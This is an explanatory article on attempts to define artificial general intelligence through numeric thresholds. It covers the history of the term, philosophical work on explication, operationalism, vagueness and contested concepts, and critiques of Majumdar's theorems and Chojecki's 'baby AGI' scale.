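# Defining AGI by numeric thresholds

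## What is a numeric gate, and why attach one to the term AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to machines whose abilities would be about as broad as a human's. Researchers have used the term since the early 2000s, and companies now put it in mission statements and contracts, but no definition is generally accepted. Some authors, companies and forecasters have tried to define it with numbers. A numeric gate is a measurable condition, or a set of conditions, that a system must meet before people apply a label to it.

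Recent claims of AGI show what happens without a numeric gate. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". Neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), so anyone who disagreed with them had nothing to check.

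### Where the term came from

The oldest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would each make an armed standoff between equals unstable. Gubrud used the term for systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a human mind "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His test was whether they could replace people at jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, and he did not require them to be conscious. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, credits Gubrud with the first use but omits the words "industrial or military" from its quotation, which makes his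 definition look broader than it was.

The term did not spread from there. A few years later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on machines with broad abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI, as he explained in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date the suggestion to 2001 and say that Legg did not know Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers "2002 or so" and says he heard about Gubrud only years later. The book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), came out at the end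 of November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date.

The two editors wanted a label for a research programme, and their definition seems to suit that purpose. In the version Burnell and colleagues quote, an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves varied problems in varied settings, and learns to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. The definition doesn't compare the system with humans, and it contains nothing to count. Goertzel later conceded that "general" was a problematic word, because every real system is better at some problems than at others, and that nobody has a completely clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

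In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says the term AGI attracted computer scientists who felt that projects such as the chess machine Deep Blue had narrowed their field. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as an insult to everybody else's research. Mitchell says that later, as robots kept failing at manual jobs, common definitions shrank to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

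OpenAI brought paid work into the definition with its charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported as new that April. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This looks much closer to something one could test, because it has a comparison group (humans), a domain (economically valuable work) and a quantity (most). But it doesn't specify how to measure "most", and measuring by occupations, tasks, hours worked or wages earned could give four different answers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, find the same ambiguity about which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

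OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. A 2024 copy of its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by the company's chief executive, restates the mission without defining the term. In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, Altman said that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". If he is right, a gate is a line that people have drawn for some purpose, and that purpose has to justify where they drew it.

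### The parts of a gate

A finished gate has six parts. One is a battery, which is a fixed set of tasks with rules for marking them. A firm that wants to know whether a system can do accountancy might use a hundred sets of accounts to reconcile.

The scoring rule turns the marked answers into a number, and small changes to the rule can change that number substantially. Suppose one system always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and never the other 20, while a second has an 80% chance of solving each task. If they attempt each task once, both score about 80. If they attempt each task five times and a task counts as solved when at least three attempts succeed, the first system still scores 80, but the second scores about 94. If all five attempts must succeed, the second system's score falls to about 33.

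The next part is the axis, the dimension that the number supposedly measures, which here is accounting ability. A claim about an axis always covers more than the battery tests. Mitchell criticizes giving machines the bar exam because a machine may be unable to do what a person with the same score could do. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

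Raw scores are hard to interpret on their own, so the designer of a gate may rescale them between two anchors, which are reference performances set to 0 and 1. If the raw score is *x*, the lower anchor *a* and the upper anchor *b*, the rescaled score is (*x* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*). Suppose a system scores 62, and the anchors are an untrained adult who scores 40 and a leading accountant who scores 80. The rescaled score is 22/40, or 0.55. If the upper anchor is instead an average accountant who scores 65, the rescaled score is 22/25, or 0.88. If the threshold, the number that separates a pass from a fail, is 0.8, the same system fails against the leading accountant and passes against the average one.

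The decision rule then determines whether a system's results qualify it as AGI. A conjunctive rule requires the system to pass every gate, while a compensatory rule allows a high score on one axis to make up for a low score on another.

Published schemes often supply only some of these parts. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed six levels of AI, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", with thresholds described in words. As Scientific American reported, they did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human level for comparison.

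The gaps are harder to notice when the wording sounds complete. For example, a hypothetical gate might apply the label AGI to any system that "matches a professional on 80% of tasks, unaided, for less than the professional's fee". Only the 80% is exact, and the following still has to be decided.

| Words in the gate | Choices left open |
|---|---|
| "matches" | Who grades the work, and whether they know which pieces came from the machine; whether a tie counts; whether speed counts as well as quality; how heavily one disastrous error weighs against many good answers |
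| "a professional" | Which profession; a beginner, an average practitioner or a leading one; one person or a panel; what tools and how much time the person gets |
| "80%" | A share of tasks, of working hours or of economic value; one attempt, the best of several or all of several; how large a margin of error to allow |
| "of tasks" | Who picks the tasks, and how many; whether they include physical work, dealings with clients or projects that last for weeks; whether developers can see them beforehand; whether the set ever changes |
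| "unaided" | Whether a person may write detailed instructions, answer a question midway, restart a failed run or check the result; which software and reference works the system may use; whether several copies may work together |
| "for less than the professional's fee" | The price to a customer or the cost of running the system; whether failed attempts and human checking go on the bill; an hourly fee or a fee for the job; in which country and which year |
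| (nothing) | Who runs the test; who may dispute the result; whether a system keeps the label after failing a later test |

Changing a single row of this table can reverse the verdict. Suppose that 80 of the hundred accounting tasks take a professional one hour each and the other 20 take forty hours each, and that the system matches the professional on all the short tasks and none of the long ones. The system has then reached 80% of the tasks but only 80 of the 880 working hours, or about 9%.

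### What people want gates for

Which choices are sensible depends on what the gate is for. People have at least four uses in mind.

One reason to attach a numeric gate to AGI is to settle contracts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?*, remarked that for practical purposes AGI might be the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chooses to end its contractual obligations to Microsoft, its investor and partner. But if one party can choose when to declare the gate passed, the other has little protection. A contractual gate therefore needs a judge whom both sides accept, evidence that both can inspect, and a verdict with a definite date. It doesn't need to capture the nature of intelligence, since two firms can agree on any proxy they like.

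Forecasters need a question that strangers can settle years later from public evidence, using the original wording. Sarma and colleagues explain that forecasting platforms such as Metaculus must write concrete resolution criteria for this reason. The criteria narrow the target and make it easier to reach, so the platforms' dates for AGI are probably earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

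Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The RAND report, whose text language models largely drafted under human review, defines "high-level machine intelligence" in its summary as machines that outperform humans at every task, but in a later chapter as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. A forecaster who learned which meaning was intended might well want to change the date.

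A rule that obliges someone to act needs a gate that is triggered early. The OpenAI charter has such a rule. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Although the figures resemble a threshold, they apply to a forecast of an event that the charter defines only loosely. OpenAI, the rival and an outsider could each arrive at a different probability, and there is no test to decide between them.

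Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that people can observe, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. Training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, is comparatively easy to observe and is known before anyone tests the finished system. They still consider compute crude, because it does not determine what the system can do and because developers have a reason to game the limit. Someone designing a trigger may accept false alarms for the sake of early warning, but in a contract a false alarm could deprive one side of its rights.

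Researchers can track progress without a pass mark. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose to test a system on tasks kept private, and to give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would then calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms. The resulting profile could show that a system beats the median person in nine faculties but fails badly at memory, which a single "fail" would hide. The researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system in the 99th percentile on all ten, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

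One gate seems unlikely to serve all four uses well. Researchers want secret tasks that are replaced when a benchmark saturates, which leading benchmarks often do within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. Forecasters want a test that does not change, and parties to a contract want to see the tasks that determine payment. A profile without a threshold cannot settle a bet. Lawmakers face a similar difficulty. Pei Wang of Temple University told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

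Attempts to put numbers on AGI, including the gates Przemyslaw Chojecki proposed in 2025 for "baby AGI", draw on four conditions. Task parity means performing as well as a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks. Autonomy is how much work a system completes without human help. Coordination is whether several AI agents working together do better than one agent with the same total budget. Cost is how expensive it is to have the system do the work compared with an alternative, usually paying a person.

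All four are older than the gates. The charter's eleven-word definition includes autonomy and a comparison with human work. The other two appear alongside Gubrud's 1997 definition, where he imagines "armies" of networked machines working on large problems and expects computers to overtake brains "on a per-cost basis" within a few decades.

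## Can a vague word be given a sharp boundary without changing its meaning?

Anyone who defines AGI by numbers replaces a vague concept with a more exact one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this procedure explication and explained it most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, explication begins with examples and informal explanations that pick out one use of the old word and a purpose for sharpening it. Someone who explicates "true", for instance, must decide whether they are interested in true sentences or true friends before replacing the old concept with a new one. Carnap's example of a successful replacement was heat, where people moved from "warm" to "warmer than" and then to temperatures in degrees.

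### Carnap's four requirements

Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, other things being equal, simple. He treated all four as matters of degree.

A new definition can stay similar to a word's old meaning and still reclassify some things. Biologists stopped classing whales as fish because a narrower concept of fish was more useful in research, and Carnap accepted such changes even where the old usage had been clear. A numeric definition of AGI may likewise reclassify some systems. But a threshold that counted the chess machine Deep Blue as AGI would stray too far from the term's meaning, since researchers adopted the term partly to distinguish their goal from such machines. A threshold can also be too strict. If it requires expert results in fifty professions, it excludes every person who has ever lived, which is odd if people are the model for general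 intelligence.

A numeral makes only part of a definition exact, as with the hypothetical gate in which only the 80% was exact. A definition can also become much more exact without any numeral. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet", which the International Astronomical Union defined in 2006. A planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto lost the label and the other eight planets kept it, although nothing about Pluto had changed.

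A fruitful concept helps people state general laws. Temperature, for example, appears in the law that relates the pressure and volume of a gas. A fruitful AGI threshold would support claims such as "systems that pass can learn unfamiliar office software in a day" or "firms that use them need half as many supervisors". If passing predicts nothing beyond performance on the test battery itself, the definition is exact but of little scientific use, and choosing a cutoff of 80% over 75% will not help.

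Simplicity is the least important requirement, so a gate with two axes is preferable to one with ten only if it does about as well on the others.

Carnap noted that some psychological concepts might have no adequate quantitative version, and that a ranking or a classification could then be more fruitful. General intelligence may be such a concept. Researchers might be able to show that one system is more general than another without finding any score at which generality begins.

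Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an ordinary concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear once people state them more exactly. Both points apply to AGI. A score of 83 against a threshold of 80 settles whether a payment is due under a contract that uses that threshold, but it does little to show whether the machine understands anything.

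A sharp boundary does change a vague word's meaning, and whether the change matters depends on the purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a concept can have several explications, none of them the "correct" one. Brun (2016) distinguishes explication, which he sees as re-engineering a concept to advance a theory, from making a concept more exact for purely practical reasons. By that distinction, a threshold in a contract must be exact but need not be fruitful, while one that researchers want to use in a theory must be both.

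### Does every test define its own concept?

The physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he argued that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations people use to measure it, a view that became known as operationalism. His main example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), was length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they infer the distance to the Moon from the time light takes to go there and back. Bridgman concluded that these are strictly two concepts, though he allowed physicists to use one name for both as long as the procedures agree, within experimental error, wherever both can be used.

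Under strict operationalism, a battery of accounting tasks and a battery of visual puzzles would define two different concepts of AGI. A new edition of either battery, or a longer time limit, would define yet another. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would multiply concepts endlessly and defeat the scientific aim of a simple, unified account. Donald Gillies pointed out that if a concept is nothing more than its measuring procedure, there is no point in asking whether the procedure is valid. A company could then define AGI as a score of 80 on its own test, and critics could prefer another test but could not call this one wrong. Bridgman later admitted that his original statement, taken out of context, went too far.

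Bridgman's caution is still useful because people use the name AGI for very different measurements. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares three prominent proposals. Google DeepMind's levels grade the depth and breadth of a system's performance, a psychometric proposal profiles its cognitive abilities, and François Chollet's approach measures how efficiently it acquires new skills. Aguilera Briones concludes that these are three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one. Bridgman's overlap rule suggests checking this by running all three measurements on the same systems and seeing whether the results agree.

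Agreement alone would not settle the matter. *Operationism again* points out that a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly may both read 37. Their agreement means something only if some underlying concept connects the two readings.

In their 1955 paper on construct validity, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way for psychologists to judge tests of qualities such as intelligence or anxiety, for which no perfect outside standard exists. They would judge each test by a network of expected relations: what the quality should cause, what should accompany it and what should make no difference to it. Researchers test these expectations one by one. When one fails, either the test or the theory behind it is at fault, and researchers need further evidence to determine which.

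Suppose a system scores 85 on the account-reconciliation battery. If the battery measures accounting ability, the system should also do well on the books of firms it has never seen, and it should need fewer corrections at work than a system that scored 60. Renaming the companies in the test should barely change its score. If renaming them cuts the score to 50, the battery was probably measuring memory of published examples, and raising the threshold from 80 to 90 would not make it measure accounting ability.

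### How thermometers earned trust

Physicists once faced a similar problem with temperature, as the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To read temperature from the height of a liquid in a tube, they had to know how the liquid expands as it warms, which they could learn only by measuring temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, where "nomic" means "to do with laws".

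The choice of liquid made a large difference to a thermometer's readings. NYU course slides on the book *Inventing Temperature* compare thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. When the mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. The first reference points were also doubtful. According to other NYU slides, early makers used a candle flame, snow or the most severe winter cold, and nobody could be certain that each was always the same temperature. Human reference scores on an AGI scale have the same weakness because they depend on who takes the test.

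In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating what the temperature should be. When his calculation gave 40, on a scale with boiling water at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. Mercury was clearly the best of the three if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton denied that it does, and nobody could check without a thermometer they already trusted.

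Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, avoided theories of heat as far as he could. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, a condition known as comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When the air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, so Regnault chose air.

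He still had no final proof and had to rely on trained judgement about when the agreement was good enough, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. In The HPS Podcast's introduction to an interview with Chang, this means that investigators begin from an imperfect position and use their results to correct it.

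Designers of AGI gates could copy Regnault's method without any theory of intelligence by building two versions of a battery from the same recipe but with different tasks, then checking whether the same systems pass both. If the verdicts differ, the gate is unreliable, but agreement shows only that the gate is consistent with itself. According to the NYU slides, several types of thermometer might each have passed Regnault's test and still disagreed with one another. Something similar could easily happen with AGI, since an accounting battery and a puzzle battery might both be repeatable yet rank systems differently.

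The comparison with temperature then starts to fail. Regnault's test assumes that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. A system that is excellent at language and poor at memory may have no single level of intelligence, so two test batteries may disagree even if neither is faulty.

People also knew enough about fires and metals to connect the heat of a kiln with ordinary heat before they could measure a kiln's temperature properly. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns hot enough to vaporize mercury by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, his air furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Daniell could tell that some of Wedgwood's figures were far too high, because silver melts soon after it becomes bright red, without the great increase in fuel that the figures implied.

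Interpreting human test scores also relies on background knowledge about people. Mitchell's objection to the bar exam suggests that this knowledge doesn't carry over to machines, so an examiner has to test them separately for abilities such as noticing that a page of a client's letter is missing.

Another difference is that an AI system, unlike air, can be prepared for the test. Developers can train it on tasks that resemble the battery, and they have more reason to do so once passing brings money or prestige. The test may then stop being a fair sign of wider ability, even if it was one before.

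### One more task

Even a valid test battery doesn't settle where to put the threshold. Imagine a battery of 1,000 small tasks. A system that can do none of them is not AGI. Teaching a system that isn't AGI one more small task, such as converting a date from one format to another, never seems to make it AGI. But if that is true at every step, a system that can do all 1,000 is not AGI either.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap, because adding one grain of sand never seems to turn something into a heap. Let *F*(*n*) stand for "a system that can do *n* of the tasks is AGI". The argument is then:

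1. *F*(0) is false.
2. For every *n* from 0 to 999, if *F*(*n*) is false, then *F*(*n* + 1) is false.
3. Therefore *F*(1,000) is false.

The argument also works in reverse. If a system that can do every task in the battery is AGI, and losing the ability to do one small task never stops a system from being AGI, then a system that can do none of the tasks is also AGI.

Most philosophers reject the second premise in some form. Some, including Timothy Williamson, think a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. Others hold that statements about borderline cases are true to a degree, or are neither true nor false. None of these views gives a designer a number to use for a gate.

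The second premise is also weaker for AGI than for heaps, because tasks differ from one another much more than grains of sand do. One task on the list could be "Learn an unfamiliar job in a week from its manual", and a system that gained this ability might well deserve a new label. The argument is most convincing for a test made up of small tasks of similar difficulty.

A gate with a threshold of 800 stipulates that *F*(799) is false and *F*(800) is true. The choice of 800 over 799 is arbitrary, but so is an age of majority. People don't suddenly become mature when they turn eighteen. The law sets a fixed age because courts, banks and election officials need the same answer quickly, and assessing each person's maturity would be slow and open to favouritism.

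This defence of arbitrary lines works only if the measured quantity tracks what matters over large differences, even if it doesn't over small ones. Age tracks maturity in this way, since most forty-year-olds are more mature than most five-year-olds, but a count of completed tasks does so for general intelligence only if the tasks are a valid test of it. It also helps that officials can check a date of birth and that practice doesn't change a person's age. Test scores, by contrast, have a margin of error, and developers can train systems for the test.

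The harm from misjudging cases near the line must also be smaller than the harm from having no line. A seventeen-year-old who has to wait three months to vote loses little. If billions of dollars in a contract depend on the difference between 799 and 800, an error costs far more, although the parties may still prefer that risk to years in court.

The defence fails when people treat the threshold as a discovery. If a system's score rises from 799 to 800 and its owner announces a new kind of mind, the comparison with the age of majority doesn't support the claim, because turning 18 isn't evidence that a person has just matured. The law also sets different ages for different purposes. Americans can vote at 18 but can't buy alcohol until 21. Similarly, a contract and a safety rule need different thresholds for AGI.

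### Is "intelligence" an essentially contested concept?

A stipulated boundary is useful only if people accept it. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that competent users of some concepts, such as art and democracy, will never stop disputing their proper use. He called these essentially contested concepts. To call a country a democracy is partly to praise it, and democracy has several components, which people can reasonably weigh differently.

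Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie attributed to essentially contested concepts. It expresses approval, it is internally complex, its use is open to revision as new cases arise, and the rival parties know that others dispute their usage. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the rivals also recognize a shared exemplar, which is another of Gallie's conditions. The human mind seems a good candidate, since most definitions of AGI compare machines with it. People admire different things in the human mind, such as its range, its speed of learning or the work it can do, and this is the sort of disagreement Gallie described. "Intelligence" is therefore plausibly an essentially contested concept.

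The case for "AGI" is weaker, because the term may be ambiguous. This could be tested by giving the rival concepts separate names, such as "work-AGI" and "learning-AGI". If that ended the dispute, the dispute was about words. If the parties still fought over who may use the plain term, the fight would be about its prestige, and perhaps the money that comes with it. Continued fighting seems more likely at present, but it would reflect the parties' interests more than the concept itself.

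Aguilera Briones predicts that evidence about capabilities alone will not settle the disagreement, and proposes a framework for adjudicating AGI claims. The prediction seems right for now, but a partial match with Gallie's list is weak evidence about the long run. People also once disputed how to classify whales, and biologists settled the question by finding a more useful concept.

### General relative to which tasks?

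Even if everyone agreed on what intelligence is, "general" would still need explaining. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the word has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks and how often each one comes up. He treats AGI as a relation between an agent *A*, a family of tasks, a probability distribution *μ* over those tasks, a performance measure Π and a budget *B* of resources such as computation and time. The agent has to satisfy nine axioms, which cover breadth, adaptivity, transfer, compositionality, robustness, autonomy, tool use, calibrated confidence and respect for constraints. The breadth axiom is

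P<sub>τ∼μ</sub>( Π(τ, *A*; *B*) ≥ θ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The agent must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of reaching the score θ on a task τ drawn at random from *μ*. If δ is 0.2, that probability must be at least 80%.

Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can count as AGI under one distribution and fail under another. The proof takes one task the agent does well and one it does badly, then puts all the weight on each in turn. This shows that breadth depends on the distribution, but nobody would call a distribution with a single task general, and the proof doesn't show that the agent also satisfies the axioms on transfer or tool use. More realistic weights make the point better. The system that matched a professional on 80% of accounting tasks but only 9% of the working hours would pass an 80% gate if tasks were counted equally and fail badly if they were weighted by hours.

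In his second theorem, on fragility, Majumdar claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can make an agent lose its AGI status. His proof moves a share η of the weight onto a task that the agent fails, and it works only if η is larger than δ, the failure rate that the gate allows. So the change cannot in general be arbitrarily small. Suppose the gate allows failure on 20% of tasks. An agent that fails 5% loses its status only if more than 15% of the total weight moves from tasks it passes to tasks it fails. For an agent that fails 19%, a shift of just over 1% is enough. A verdict is fragile when the agent passes by a narrow margin, which evaluators can measure. The proof that universal robustness is impossible has a similar gap, because its last step holds only if δ is zero.

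Another of Majumdar's theorems shows that, for a finite family of tasks, an agent's lowest average score across all weightings equals its score on its worst task. He infers that no definition of AGI based on an expected-performance threshold can be independent of the distribution, but the theorem supports a narrower conclusion. An agent that reaches the threshold on every task passes under every weighting, so a definition that required this would depend on which tasks the family contains but not on their weights.

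Majumdar claims that AGI is undecidable, meaning that no computable procedure can take any agent's code and always determine correctly whether the agent meets the definition. He relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It shows that no program can take any other program's code and always decide correctly whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions, that a computer can simulate their interaction, and that some agents meet the definition of AGI while others don't. But all his agents respect a fixed budget, and Rice's theorem concerns programs without such a restriction, so he needs more argument than he gives to apply the theorem to them.

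The theorem doesn't apply to a finite test. An evaluator with 1,000 tasks and a time limit for each doesn't need to predict an agent's behaviour from its code. The evaluator can run the agent and count its correct answers, and the time limits ensure that the test ends. No program can determine in every case whether another program will ever stop, but anyone can check whether a program stops within an hour by running it for that long.

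Majumdar also infers that an agent cannot certify itself as AGI, and that self-improvement plans that depend on such certification are ill-posed. But his proof rules out a procedure that works for every agent, and an agent checking itself or its successor needs to be right about only that one agent.

He accepts that an agent can improve its results on finite benchmarks but denies that it can certify its performance on unseen tasks drawn from *μ*. If evaluators drew the battery at random from *μ*, they could estimate that performance within some margin of error, but not prove it. He also calls AGI timelines "category errors" when they don't specify the distribution and the method of evaluation. That criticism doesn't apply to a forecast tied to a published battery with fixed weights, a budget and a threshold.

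## What do the "baby AGI" gates say?

The Autonomous AI (AAI) scale sets weights and thresholds for AGI but has no battery of tests yet. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) sorts systems into levels, an idea borrowed from the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they can extract. Level 0 is fixed automation, such as a script that copies invoices into a spreadsheet. Level 1 is a language model that uses tools, level 2 is "self-improving AI", level 3 is "baby AGI", level 4 is "full AGI" and level 5 is superintelligence.

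Chojecki describes six kinds of task that a future test battery, OWA-Bench, should contain, but he released no tasks. In one kind, an agent would build a small software product and maintain it for thirty days while the packages it depends on keep changing. He also tested no real system, so the paper contains no evidence about which level any existing system has reached. Its only scores are for four imaginary systems, and he labels them synthetic.

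### Ten axes and an index

Evaluators would measure a system on ten axes and use two anchors to convert each raw result to a score from 0 to 1. The lower anchor is usually a well-tuned agent built on a single language model, and the upper one is a team of experts or the best possible score on a hard set of tasks. A planning score of 0.7 would mean the system's result was 70% of the way from the single-model agent's to the experts'. Any result below the lower anchor counts as 0, and any result above the upper anchor counts as 1.

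The thresholds in this table are minimums.

| Axis | Raw measurement | Level 3, "baby AGI" | Level 4, "full AGI" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions in a row without interruption, up to a cap | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Generality | Share of task families in which average quality reaches the family's own threshold | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Planning | Longest chain of dependent steps the system carries out, up to a target length | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
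| Memory | Slowness of forgetting over days, averaged with success at retrieving recorded facts | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Tool economy | Range of tools, and success after their interfaces change | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Self-revision | Gains from changes the system made to itself | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Coordination | Extra quality from several agents on the same total budget as one | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Embodiment | A robot's reliability and safety, and the match between simulated and real results | optional | optional | 0.5 |
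| World-model fidelity | Accuracy of the probabilities the system gives for checkable statements | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Economic throughput | Tasks per hour at the target quality, divided by cost per hour | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |

Self-revision has the largest weight. In Chojecki's example, an agent writes a new index for its own files, and its retrieval score on held-out questions rises from 0.78 to 0.84. A frozen copy of the agent, tested at the same times, rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so evaluators credit the new index with a gain of 0.04. They multiply this by the share of the work the agent did without people, here 0.9, and get 0.036. They add up these gains over a reporting period and divide by a target gain. With his target of 0.10, this change gives a raw score of 0.36. Two such changes give 0.72, which is enough for level 4 if the anchors are 0 and 1. With a target of 0.50, the agent would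 need nine such changes to reach level 4.

For world-model fidelity, evaluators average the squared errors of the system's probabilities and compare the result with that of a simple reference predictor. A reference that always gives 50% has an average squared error of 0.25. A system that always assigns 90% to its answers, and is right 90% of the time, has an average of 0.09 and a raw score of 1 − 0.09/0.25, or 0.64. To score 0.75, both percentages would have to be about 93%.

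The AAI-Index combines the axes into a weighted geometric mean,

*C* = ( ∏ *x*<sup>*w*</sup> )<sup>1/*W*</sup>,

where *x* is the score on an axis, *w* is the weight of that axis and *W* is the sum of the weights. A geometric mean penalizes uneven profiles. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, and a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. A system that only equalled the baseline agent at memory would therefore have an index of zero, even if it matched the experts at everything else.

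Chojecki's illustration doesn't follow this formula. Two of his four imaginary systems score zero on self-revision, so their index should be zero, but he gives them 0.13 and 0.40. The 0.40 is the ordinary average of that system's nine scores. He also gives a third system its ordinary average, 0.47, where the formula yields 0.43. No finding depends on these invented numbers, but anyone who used them as a guide would miss the formula's penalty for uneven profiles.

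### Improvement, maintenance and expansion

High scores alone don't earn a system level 3. It also has to be improving, and Chojecki measures this with a self-improvement coefficient,

κ = d*C*/d*R*,

where *R* is the total cost of what the system has done so far, including computing, software fees and operators' time. If the index rises from 0.60 to 0.63 while the system spends $3,000, κ is 0.01 per $1,000. Spending the money twice as fast would double the improvement per day but leave κ unchanged. The formula would also count gains from a human engineer's patch, so evaluators have to exclude those separately, as his rules require.

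Level 2 requires κ to stay above zero for seven consecutive days in at least one domain. Levels 3 and 4 require κ to reach a threshold κ* in several domains. This requirement most distinguishes the scale from a list of test scores, but Chojecki gives κ* no value and leaves the evaluator to publish one before the audit.

Two further tests check whether improvements last and whether the system can extend its own abilities. To pass the maintenance test, a system must keep a set share of its index for a set number of days, by default 80% for seven days at level 2. During that time, evaluators change websites and update software libraries, and nobody may repair the system. To pass the expansion test, the system must find, install and use at least one new family of tools and do significantly better on tasks that need it. Evaluators then disable the new tools. If the gain doesn't disappear, something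 else caused it and the system fails.

The default maintenance test is lenient. If a system exactly meets every level 3 threshold and then loses a fifth of its score on every axis, its index also falls by exactly a fifth, so it still passes. But it now misses every level 3 threshold, and its scores are only high enough for level 2.

Besides meeting the scores in the table, a level 3 system must have κ of at least κ* in multiple domains, remember a project over at least 30 days, and pass the expansion test. A level 4 system must match human professionals across all task families, sustain κ at or above κ* across domains, deliver complete projects at a cost competitive with expert teams, and continue to pass both the maintenance and expansion tests.

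A later part of the paper proposes more conditions, drawn from a psychometric definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. At levels 2 and 3, at least 85% of the items a system retrieves must be correct, at most 5% may be wrong, and its working memory and delayed recall must reach the human median. Level 3 also requires the system's average across six cognitive abilities, including reasoning and long-term memory, to roughly match that of a typical well-educated adult. The 85% condition has no effect because Chojecki defines the error rate as the share of items that are not correct, so a system with at most 5% errors is already at least 95% correct.

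### The BabyAGI of 2023

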